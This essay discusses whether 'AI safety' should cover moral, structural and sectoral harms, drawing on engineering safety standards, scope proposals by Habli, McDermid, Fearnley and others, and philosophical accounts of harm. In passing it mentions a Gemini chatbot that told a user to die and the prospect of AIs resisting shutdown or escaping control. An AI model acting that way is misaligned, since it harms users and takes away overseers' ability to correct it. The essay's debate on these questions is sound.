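# Should AI safety cover moral and sectoral harms from the use of AI?

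## What did "safety" mean before AI, and which harms did it leave out?

AI safety is a field of research and public policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, but people in the field disagree about which harms count. Long before AI reached the public, "safety" had a fairly definite meaning in engineering. It meant a tolerably low risk of death, injury and damage to property, and later of damage to the environment. AI can also cause other kinds of harm. An automated decision can humiliate someone without injuring them, and a score that is harmless in a budget office can do considerable harm in a hospital. Some researchers and public bodies want "safety" to include harms like these, while others think the word would then mean very little. Both sides start from the engineers' definition, which is less purely technical than it first looks.

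### The engineering definition

The definition comes from a discipline called safety science or system safety. Aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the United States was building, according to *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, an MIT News interview with one of the field's leading figures. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk of What?* that it spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries in the decades up to the 1980s.

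ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, kept the whole phrase in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) and added "caused by the use of AI". The word "use" matters because it ties the definition to what happens when people use AI in a particular setting.

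Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and engineers often multiply the two. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death then equals a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a thousand deaths, because both come to 0.001 expected deaths. Many people would accept one of these risks and refuse the other, so the definition also needs the word "unacceptable".

No machine is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable, and measurement can't settle that. The 1990 ISO/IEC guide called estimating a risk "an empirical scientific activity", but said that judging whether the risk was acceptable depended on the society concerned. A later edition, *Safety aspects* (1999), lists some factors in that judgement, including benefit to the user, cost and social convention. Habli adds two questions, acceptable to whom and given what else, and argues that the people who bear a risk, or representatives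 such as regulators, should help answer them.

So the old definition of safety always involved value judgements about what was "unacceptable", but not about what counted as "harm", which was limited to a short, mostly physical list.

### Which harms counted

The first edition of ISO/IEC's safety guide, published in 1990, defined harm as physical injury and damage to health or property. ISO/IEC told people drafting standards to look for hazards such as sharp edges, electric shock, extreme temperatures, fire, chemicals, germs and radiation. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment. The third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), dropped the word "physical" before "injury". The deletion isn't among the main changes listed in the foreword, so it is hard to know how much the guide's drafters meant by it.

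It is unclear how far the traditional definition of safety covered psychological injury. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) includes severe forms, such as trauma. Fearnley and colleagues, a larger group that includes Habli, describe psychological injury as peripheral, since engineers worried about a pilot's mental overload largely because overloaded pilots make dangerous mistakes. The second description fits the standards better, as none of the three editions mentions the mind in its definition of harm.

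Physical harm dominated for so long partly because hardly anyone disputes that it is bad, so regulators could act on it without taking a political side, as Fearnley and colleagues point out. It is also visible and countable. The safety-engineering glossary *Definitions* measures severity by the number of deaths, severe injuries and minor injuries, and by the cost of replacing what broke and cleaning up pollution. Engineers can use these agreed units to compare two designs, but it is hard to name a unit for humiliation or for lost trust in the courts. The machines of the time also had limited reach. A reactor control system, for example, followed fixed rules inside one plant and had few ways to insult people or influence an election.

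Safety was not always limited to the physical list, though. The same glossary also counts any other loss that regulators or affected parties consider harmful. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* includes failed missions, damaged reputations and legal entanglements among the losses that safety work should prevent. Her approach also underlies STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method of hazard analysis that begins with a list of losses to avoid. The handbook definition that the Eclipse Foundation reproduces ends with "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". An analyst could therefore include "loss of dignity" on the list, though this doesn't show that the rest of the method would work for it.

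### Safety belongs to a system in its setting

Engineers also call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way the parts of a system interact with each other and with their surroundings. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), uses the example of a valve. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability in a laboratory, where reliability is the probability that it will do what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. The engineer can't determine there whether the valve is safe, because that depends on the plant around it. Similarly, a gun that fires dependably is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, though it is equally reliable in both.

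People have died because a component's safety record in one aircraft was treated as sufficient evidence of its safety in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was evidence enough. That record may have been good evidence about the tanker, but the subsystem on the MAX differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

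Conversely, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) observe in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* that an arrangement can be safe even if the AI controlling a dangerous process is not. For instance, an unreliable controller could be safe to use if a simple, separate mechanism always shut the process down in time.

### Model, system and deployment

Suppose a company builds a triage app on top of a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more. The model only turns text into text. The app adds a screen where patients type their symptoms, instructions about which questions to ask, a rule that sorts the answers into "emergency", "today" and "can wait", and a log. The model and these additions together make up the system.

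Then a clinic buys the app and puts it at the front desk. The deployment includes the clinic's patients, some of them elderly or writing in a second language, the nurse who does or doesn't check the "can wait" list, and what happens when that nurse is ill. Two clinics can run the same app on the same model, and it may be acceptably safe in the one where a nurse rereads every "can wait" within ten minutes but unsafe in the one that bought it to do without the nurse. Habli raises concerns about both the constantly changing setting of patient triage, which weakens safety evidence, and overreliance on technology to make up for staff shortages.

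General-purpose models make this harder. Habli argues that their developers often avoid stating a purpose, so nobody can say in advance which harms are likely. The clinic knows the purpose, but it usually can't see enough of the model or its training data to estimate the risk.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under recital 97, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when other components, such as a user interface, are added. By that reasoning, the European Commission treats AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, as typically being systems, since they usually have an interface. The terms are still not used consistently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines this problem, which matters legally because the Act gives different duties to providers of models and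 providers of systems. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" more broadly to include the organization that uses the software, covering everything from training data to procurement, staff incentives and office culture.

### Five kinds of harm

Physical harm is death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A self-driving car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog and hits a cyclist causes physical harm.

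Psychological harm is emotional or mental suffering, from distress to illness. Fearnley and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low enough to include frustration and sadness, and leave the question of whether the risk is acceptable to the risk assessment. In one of their cases, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents. The reply called the user a burden on society and ended with a plea for the user to die.

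Structural harm, which some authors call systemic harm, occurs through changes in social, political or economic arrangements. Fearnley and Habli give the example of convincing AI-made propaganda that undermines trust in democratic institutions. Such propaganda can do this even if no individual reader suffers detectable medical or financial harm.

Moral harm is a wrong to a person's standing or dignity, or damage to someone's capacity to judge and act morally. Automated systems have falsely accused people of being in debt. If the office responsible notices such an error and withdraws the demand within an hour, the recipient has paid nothing and perhaps lost no sleep, but a public body has still treated an honest person as a defaulter. Philosophers disagree about whether a wrong that has no other effect on its victim is a harm. A caseworker who has approved hundreds of the system's accusations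 may also be harmed, by losing the habit of asking whether they are fair.

Sectoral harm depends on the purpose, duties and safeguards of the sector that uses the AI. Kroll and colleagues take an example from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in which a machine-learning model in American healthcare helped to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. The model used each patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. The same score might have been accurate and harmless as a forecast of spending, but it did damage because a health service used it to decide who needed help.

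These terms classify harms in different ways. "Physical" and "psychological" refer to what is damaged, "structural" to how the damage comes about, and "sectoral" to the setting, so one event can fit several terms. A patient who misses care because of a bad score may get sicker, which is a physical harm. The gap between Black and white patients may also widen, which is a structural harm. Many people would add that the patient was owed equal treatment and did not get it.

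The overlap matters for the proposal to widen safety because sectoral and moral harms would require different changes. Many sectoral harms are ordinary injuries that an assessor can see only by looking at the setting, which has always been standard advice in safety science. Moral harms would add a new kind of loss to the list. Neither kind of harm has an obvious place in the existing catalogues. Fearnley and colleagues review two influential ones, by Shelby and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues, and neither catalogue has a main heading for moral or sectoral harm. The nearest entries include stereotyping, privacy violations and loss of agency.

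### How AI safety took shape

Part of AI safety grew out of the engineering tradition. Fearnley and Habli describe technical work on robustness and reliability, on inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, and on the ways systems fail. Such work naturally focuses on accidents, and current definitions keep that emphasis. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety in terms of "unintended harmful outcomes". Habli likewise classes unintended harm as safety and malicious harm as security. That division suits crashes and hacking but fits some moral harms less well, since an office can deliberately use AI in a degrading way without malice.

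A second strand looked ahead to machines that people might not be able to control. Kroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky (2008) and Bostrom (2014) among the works that treated AI as too new for traditional ideas of safety. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues described the field's practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", in a study of its culture that Fearnley and Habli quote. Fearnley and Habli class this concern, like the concern with injustice, as an expansion of the engineers' concept of safety. That is only partly convincing, because human extinction would be physical harm on anyone's definition. The new elements are the speculative, long-range reasoning and the fear of losing human control.

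Governments then took up the term. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted, sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and listed bias and labour market disruption among the societal harms. How broad the term should be has been disputed ever since, even between versions of the same paper. In the 2024 draft of *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli called for a concept "both expansive and specific" that would cover everything from social bias to physical accidents. The 2025 version drops that line but still describes moral, political and social harms as "significant and concerning", whether they belong to AI safety or to responsible AI more broadly.

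The field was slower to adopt the engineers' insistence on assessing the whole system. Kroll and colleagues argue that most AI safety work tries to improve or test the model by training it to behave as intended, probing it for known failures, scoring it on benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) and adding filters. They accept that good scores are necessary but deny that they establish safety, because safety depends on the whole system, which is also why a laboratory can't certify a valve. Their paper is polemical, but the field's own statement of priorities takes a similar position on this point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes system safety, which it defines as covering AI systems together with the context of their deployment. It also acknowledges that system safety audits are not yet common in AI.

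## Should AI safety cover every harm that AI does?

Studying the whole system tells an assessor where harm may arise, but not which harms belong under "safety". Some researchers would stay close to the engineers' short list, and others would count every harm that AI causes. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, an article in a newsletter for safety engineers, compare the options with the help of six scenarios:

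- A: a generative AI system spreads fake news, and people lose confidence in independent regulators.
- B: an AI system that courts use in sentencing makes racially biased recommendations.
- C: a self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes.
- D: an AI system that supports clinical decisions weakens trust in the judgement of human clinicians.
- E: an AI health screening system matches or beats the existing service overall, but does worse for patients with dark skin.
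- F: AI-generated posts on social media undermine confidence in election results.

### Five possible scopes

Habli and McDermid's broad scope includes ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms, so it covers all six scenarios. Their traditional scope covers physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property and the environment. The other three scopes progressively widen the traditional one. The refined scope adds social and ethical problems that end in physical, psychological or environmental harm, such as a missed illness in scenario E. The direct causation scope adds wider harms that directly cause such harm, and the comprehensive scope adds those that contribute to it indirectly or form part of the background.

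| Scope | A: trust in regulators | B: biased sentencing | C: car crash | D: trust in clinicians | E: unequal screening | F: trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traditional | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refined | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Direct causation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

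Habli and McDermid favour the comprehensive scope. They think the broad scope might overwhelm safety engineers' current methods, and that the traditional one leaves out too much. The comprehensive scope keeps the focus on physical, psychological and environmental harm, makes equity an explicit concern, and includes other problems as causes of harm.

In scenario D, for example, nurses who no longer trust a doctor's judgement may follow a mistaken recommendation from the software, and a patient may get the wrong drug. An assessor would record the loss of trust as a cause and the injury as the harm. In scenario A, loss of trust also leads to injury, but through more steps. If people stop believing a medicines regulator, some will ignore its warning about a dangerous batch.

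Scenarios A and F are nearly the same event, in which an institution loses credibility because of false content, yet the scheme includes A and only "perhaps" includes F. Habli and McDermid also hesitate over Scenario B because its direct impact is harder to establish, but a biased recommendation can lead very directly to an extra year in prison. The problem seems to be that their list of final harms omits lost liberty and unequal treatment. The prisoner may well suffer psychologically, which would bring the case into scope, but then the bias would matter only because of the distress. Anyone who thinks moral harm should count in itself will find even the comprehensive scope too narrow.

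### The case for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a much broader definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. The harm can be a biased loan decision or a terrorist attack. Because the definition includes development, it also covers what Habli and McDermid call upstream harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data.

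Many researchers would probably agree, if asked, that AI safety should cover every harm that AI does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field nevertheless behaves as if its scope were narrower. Philosophers call the concept people think they are using the manifest concept, and the one that governs their choices the operative concept. For example, a company might define safety as preventing harm from AI and still send every question about bias to a separate ethics team.

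Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about two tendencies. One is to reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. They see this in how the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, describes itself, and in a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that work counts only if it uses engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, and legal proposals such as licences for models that took a great deal of computing power to train. They don't object to using engineers' methods, only to requiring them.

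They use conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept it would be best to have, whatever people currently mean by the word. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps to reduce harm from AI.

Critics of restricting AI safety to catastrophe point out that research on detecting unusual inputs has little in common with philosophical research on power-seeking, except that both aim to prevent harm. The restriction would also separate problems that share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to both small and large harms.

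The point about shared causes is a good one, but it doesn't show that AI safety should cover every harm. Bacteria cause both food poisoning and plague, so microbiologists study both, yet restaurant inspection isn't part of epidemic planning. Similarly, people working on hate speech and on weapons instructions should read each other's papers, but they could do that from two different fields.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first funds the projects that look most likely to reduce harm from AI and consults the people who know most about reducing it. The second does this only for catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third only for projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two set aside some useful projects and experts without considering their merits.

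This resembles the fact that the best option in a full set is at least as good as the best option in half of it. But the larger set helps only if the funder chooses equally well from both. A funder that considers every harm has to compare fairer lending for a million people with a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction, and may do it badly or under political pressure. An institution with a narrower scope might choose better among fewer options.

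The comparison also leaves out everyone who works outside the safety community. If an ethics team is already dealing with unfair lending, reclassifying its work as AI safety prevents no further harm unless the new label also changes where money, attention or ideas go. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that it does. They may be right, but they support this claim about how institutions behave with arguments rather than measurements.

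They also complain that, under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that described its results in terms of future systems would count as doing safety research. Their own definition has a milder version of this problem because it depends on a project's aim. One team might study a model's errors to protect patients, and another might study the same errors to sell a better product.

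Some readers will worry that research on catastrophe would lose out under such a broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it turned out to reduce harm the most, though they suspect it won't. This is unlikely to reassure someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. But that disagreement is about how likely and how preventable a catastrophe is, which a definition can't settle.

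Even the Safety Conception doesn't cover everything that can be morally wrong with AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out many questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and transparency where people value it for its own sake. Suppose a city uses an accurate system to allocate public housing without legal authority to do so. If no applicant gets a worse result, the complaint is about legitimacy. It counts as a safety matter only if people can be harmed by a wrong that leaves them no worse off.

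### What a narrow label can hide

Deepak P. (2024), a critic of narrow definitions, argues in *AI Safety* that a shallow notion of safety could give harmful AI a "veneer" of respectability. The paper gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track gender or race. The software may have no defect by ordinary testing standards, since nobody expected it to check for such patterns, and no hacker interfered with it. The applicant has been harmed, but she usually has to prove it, and she may be unable to if the system gives no reasons. The developer can go on calling the system safe because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

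*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the related mistake of treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intended. A hiring program designed to imitate a company's past decisions could do so perfectly and still turn away women.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue on more political grounds that work on AI safety has to protect democracy, human rights and social justice as well, because people who seek money or influence through digital technology will damage those values unless someone restrains them. They observed that major AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products, while professing to invest heavily in AI safety research. The British government, meanwhile, had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose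 models behind products such as chatbots. Lazar and Nelson call for a sociotechnical approach, which treats people, organizations and technology as one system.

These arguments show that the word "safe" can mislead, but a wider definition isn't the only remedy. Deepak P.'s own subtitle calls safety "necessary, but insufficient", and someone who defines safety narrowly can agree and insist that a hiring system be fair as well as safe.

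The evidence that the label "AI safety" is already causing harm is also weak. Deepak P. compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, in which "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, with a European Parliament press release from December 2023 about ensuring that AI is safe. But we can learn little from a press release about what lawmakers had given up.

Covering more harms wouldn't prevent every misleading use of the word "safety". *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading AI companies set thresholds for their models' dangerous abilities and promise safeguards once a model crosses one. Safety engineers ask whether society will tolerate the risk from a whole system. Singhal argues that the companies mostly check a single component against limits they wrote themselves, which is closer to computer security. Meta, for example,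 promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself defines.

Singhal accepts that such safeguards can lower real risks, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. But Singhal's complaint is that companies set the limits, so it would still apply if a company added dignity and fairness to its framework.

### The case for separate names

Others think the term "AI safety" already covers too much. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a column for the news site Semafor, collects several objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, told Albergotti that he wanted one name for preventing that and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," he said, and different problems usually call for different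 thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, recommended precision, so that people worried about deepfakes, for example, would talk about deepfakes.

They are right that a biased lending model and an AI that resists shutdown call for different evidence and experts, and probably different regulators. The public would also learn very little from an announcement that a government had doubled its spending on AI safety if the money might go to either problem. But people can still use precise terms within a broad one. "Medicine" covers both eczema and brain tumours, and doctors still refer patients to the right specialist. Aguirre's advice would prevent most of the confusion whatever "AI safety" covered.

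Albergotti's own objection is that covering every harm would overload AI safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers from physical harm. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, check that every product was safe and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession has the capacity for all that. Albergotti also thinks that the people who guard against bioweapons shouldn't decide how ethnically diverse AI-generated pictures are.

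As an argument about agencies, this is persuasive. But OSHA can leave most discrimination cases alone because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles them. The comparison therefore supports a division of labour in which somebody is responsible for each kind of harm, and it fits AI only to the extent that this is true. Giving a safety institute the job of dealing with unfair lending software would be wasteful if a banking regulator already has the power and skill to do it, but if nobody has that job, a narrow remit would leave the problem unaddressed.

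Albergotti also reports a fear, which came up around a meeting of a White House advisory committee, that safety will become a partisan cause. The worry was that a term covering both content moderation and bioweapons would make the whole subject look like "woke AI" to conservatives. Alondra Nelson, Lazar's co-author, replied in the same column that many of the broader concerns have some support in both parties. She mentioned young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

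The UK's experience offers some support for this fear. According to Fearnley and colleagues, its AI Safety Institute initially included systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among its concerns. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, according to Singhal, refocused it on national security and crime. The institute's broad scope may have made it more vulnerable to this change, although a government with new priorities could have narrowed it anyway.

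Nelson and Albergotti also disagree about what "AI safety" has meant in the past. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group worried about catastrophe used the term. Nelson says that safety always had a broad meaning and that the British government was trying to narrow it. She pointed to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", as Chen (2023) reports in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. Both usages have a history, and the older one isn't necessarily more useful.

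Opponents of a broad definition also quote John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI at the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), he said that the summit's declaration had stretched "safety" from threats to life and limb to human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun." He then said he hoped this was a tacit admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. Fearnley and colleagues cite his first remark as a warning. Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor, complained in the same collection that the summit had defined safety too narrowly. Tasioulas and Mittelstadt could both be right, since the declaration's wording was broad and the summit's agenda concentrated on the most advanced models.

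A longer article in The Conversation, which shares some wording with Tasioulas's comment, objects more to the disorder of the declaration's list than to its length. For example, the list has separate entries for human rights and privacy, although privacy is usually considered a human right. The article's more serious objection is that making "safety" the theme of regulation can turn political choices into technical problems for experts in government and industry.

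A broader definition of AI safety would give safety engineers many more value judgements to make. They already make some whenever they call a risk acceptable, so a narrow definition doesn't avoid the problem. But they have no special authority on questions such as how much privacy patients should give up for faster medical research. Those are questions for public debate, so a broad definition would also need much wider public participation.

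### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

Fearnley and colleagues take a middle position. They would add psychological harm to safety assessments but leave out systemic, or structural, harm. They would place social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms under "ethical AI", a wider set of concerns that includes safety. A system would then have to be safe to count as ethical, but safety alone would not be enough.

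Fearnley and colleagues argue that AI safety should cover psychological harm, using social media as a precedent. Lawmakers had written their rules for static websites, and changed them as evidence grew that social media could contribute to depression and eating disorders. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The researchers think a similar change is needed for AI, and that psychologists' tools for assessing distress are now good enough to make it workable. They sketch how bow-tie analysis, an existing engineering technique, could be used to deal with abusive output from a chatbot.

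One of their less obvious examples is Dora, an automated assistant that consults patients of Britain's National Health Service by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the hard ones and burn out sooner.

They give two reasons for leaving out systemic harm. The first is that engineers have to identify a risk, estimate it and judge whether it is acceptable, which is hard when harms develop slowly and indirectly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI. For example, nobody could predict with much confidence how much one company's chatbot will have reduced trust in elections in ten years. The second is that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would have no clear scope.

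The practical reason is strong in a case like the chatbot and the elections. But it can't be the whole explanation, because engineers already accept environmental damage as a safety matter, and Fearnley and colleagues credit the climate crisis with helping to make it one. Few harms are slower, less direct or more political than climate change. One difference may be that engineers can measure a chimney's emissions, even if they can't trace the eventual damage. Some systemic harms may have similar early measures. For example, an assessor could set a limit on the gap in a system's error rates between racial groups without predicting the future of race relations.

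The practical reason for excluding harms, their slowness and scale, is even weaker for moral harm. A false accusation of debt happens to one identifiable person on a particular day, and the office responsible can count the letters it sent. Fearnley and colleagues mention false debt accusations and wrongful arrests, but they include them because the victims probably suffered psychologically. Their assessment therefore leaves out anyone who shrugs off the accusation. There may be better reasons to exclude moral harm, such as deep disagreement about what counts as a moral wrong.

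The boundary is also less strict than it sounds. Fearnley and colleagues object to assessing systemic harms "per se", so an engineer could presumably still examine misinformation as a cause of physical or psychological injury. Damage to an institution would fall outside a safety assessment only to the extent that it hurt nobody. This scope is very close to the comprehensive one that Habli and McDermid favour, which isn't surprising, since both also co-wrote the later paper with Fearnley.

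Fearnley and colleagues also disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini less than they seem to. Fearnley and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an engineer has to examine before calling a particular system safe, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research belongs to the field of AI safety. A university could study how recommendation algorithms affect elections as AI safety research without requiring hospitals to assess a scheduling tool's effect on elections before installing it. The overload objection is therefore much stronger against broadening the assessment of each system than against broadening the field.

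*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, contains another way to keep safety work manageable. It defines safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's behavior, but calls for thresholds of acceptable risk that reflect each sector's specific harms. A court could then focus on racial bias in sentencing software, and a factory on whether its robot might crush someone.

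### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of safety has widened, but they do not decide whether the change is good overall. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. A word comes to cover milder cases in vertical creep and new kinds of cases in horizontal creep.

In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone with less power. Its meaning has since expanded to include single and unintentional acts (vertical creep), as well as the behaviour of adults at work and abuse online (horizontal creep).

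According to Fearnley and Habli, the concept of AI safety crept vertically when researchers began to include everyday emotional wellbeing as well as trauma, and horizontally when they added systemic injustice and existential risk. Yudkowsky complains that people worried about bias are stretching the word "safety". By the engineers' definition, the rival camp, which worries about machines escaping human control, has stretched it too.

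The meaning of "safety" has broadened partly because AI can now do kinds of harm that older machines could not, although calling this "creep" sounds like a criticism.

Fearnley and Habli see two main benefits in the wider meaning. Assessors who look for more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another, as when burnout among clinicians leads to mistakes with patients. Developers also have to be clearer about which harms they have dealt with, which could improve safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Most of the safety literature still concentrates on physical harm, but a developer who knows that readers may understand "safe" in several ways has a reason to state which harms the argument covers and whom it protects. However, part of the need for this clarity arises because the word has become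 vague.

One drawback of covering every harm is that people may take serious harms less seriously, just as they may take serious bullying less seriously if every unkind remark counts as bullying. A chatbot that annoys its users could end up under the same heading as one that encourages suicide. Risk assessment partly addresses this problem, because assessors can judge a minor harm to be acceptable. But ranking harms requires a common scale, and there is no agreed scale that runs from annoyance through humiliation to death.

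Blurred boundaries can also confuse measurement. Fearnley and Habli cite work by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", which means passing off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A vague definition of safety makes this easier, because a company can advertise almost any improvement as a safety improvement. A company can also exploit a narrow definition by ignoring injustice and still calling its product safe, as Deepak P. fears. In either case, a buyer would learn more if the company stated plainly which harms it looked for and in what setting.

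### Which disagreements are only about words?

One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to give each side its own word and see what disagreement remains. Suppose everyone called Yudkowsky's project "catastrophe prevention" and work on bias "AI fairness", and stopped using "AI safety". Yudkowsky and Aguirre would have what they asked for. It would hardly matter whether biased sentencing was a safety or an ethics problem, as long as someone had the duty and the power to stop it.

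Lazar and Nelson would be no happier, because they were complaining partly about where money and attention were going. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument, which is that concern with unlikely catastrophes diverts funding and talent from people whom AI is already harming. The argument depends on both causes drawing on the same budget. Where they do, a label can determine who gets a grant, and following Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice that safety funders should support work on present harms would redirect money to that work. But a donor who cares only about extinction won't fund work on fairer lending just because it is now called AI safety.

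The dispute is also about expertise. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry instead that a narrow definition of AI safety will keep people who understand social harms out of policy discussions.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't work together much. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the fields are less separate than that figure suggests. A shared name might bring more researchers from both fields to the same conferences, but it wouldn't teach engineers what the law counts as discrimination or teach lawyers how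 to test a model.

The disagreement about priorities is probably the hardest to resolve. Someone who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone will want most of the effort to go into preventing that. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or that research can do little about it, will see more urgent problems in the use of AI in policing and welfare. A new definition of safety shouldn't change either person's mind, but evidence about the size of the risk could do so.

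People who agree about all the budgets and probabilities can still disagree about moral harm. If a court's software treats two defendants unequally but neither serves more time as a result, some people will want a safety assessor to record a harm, and others will say there was none.

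## What is a moral harm, and can AI wrong someone who loses nothing?

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with software, and the first step rejects Leila because of her ethnicity. The second step would have rejected her anyway, because she earns £18,000 a year and the bank lends only to people who earn at least £25,000. She gets the same letter on the same day as she would have otherwise, and never learns the reason.

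Most people would say the bank treated her badly, but it is hard to say what she lost. Whether the bank harmed her depends on what a harm is.

### Would Leila have been better off otherwise?

The counterfactual comparative account, a popular view of harm, compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from lacking the event.

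If the ethnicity check were removed and nothing else changed, the income check would still reject Leila. By this test, the ethnicity check left her no worse off and so did her no harm. If she had earned £30,000, she would have got the loan without the ethnicity check, and the harm would be whatever the loan was worth to her.

The counterfactual comparative account gives an assessor something to measure, but it gives strange results when a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway, a problem known as pre-emption. Bengtson, in *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, imagines a gunman who chooses his victim because the victim is Black. If a truck would have killed the same person moments later, the victim would have been no better off without the shooting. The account therefore implies that the shooting did no harm, yet the racist choice of victim was still wrong. *A Defense of the Counterfactual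 Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to five objections to the account.

Safety engineers don't compare outcomes this strictly either. If a factory robot crushed a worker who was about to die of a heart attack, the accident report would still record a death. So even though the income rule would have produced the same result without the ethnicity check, that doesn't prove that nothing happened to Leila. But the worker has a physical injury, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in her case.

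Her case is also less isolated than it looks, because the bank runs the same check on every applicant. Suppose the check rejects 1,000 people for their ethnicity, and 700 of them earn too little for a loan. The other 300 are worse off, and an auditor who looked only at them would still find the fault, but the bank did the same thing to all 1,000.

### Does a harm have to be a wrong?

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm in terms of interests, the things a person has a stake in, such as health, savings or reputation. In the loose sense, anything that sets back an interest is a harm, including an earthquake. For deciding what the criminal law may forbid, Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, used a narrower sense in which a harm must both set back someone's interests and wrong them by violating their rights. A shop that loses customers to a better rival is set back but not wronged.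 A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no trace violates the owner's rights, perhaps without setting back any of the owner's interests.

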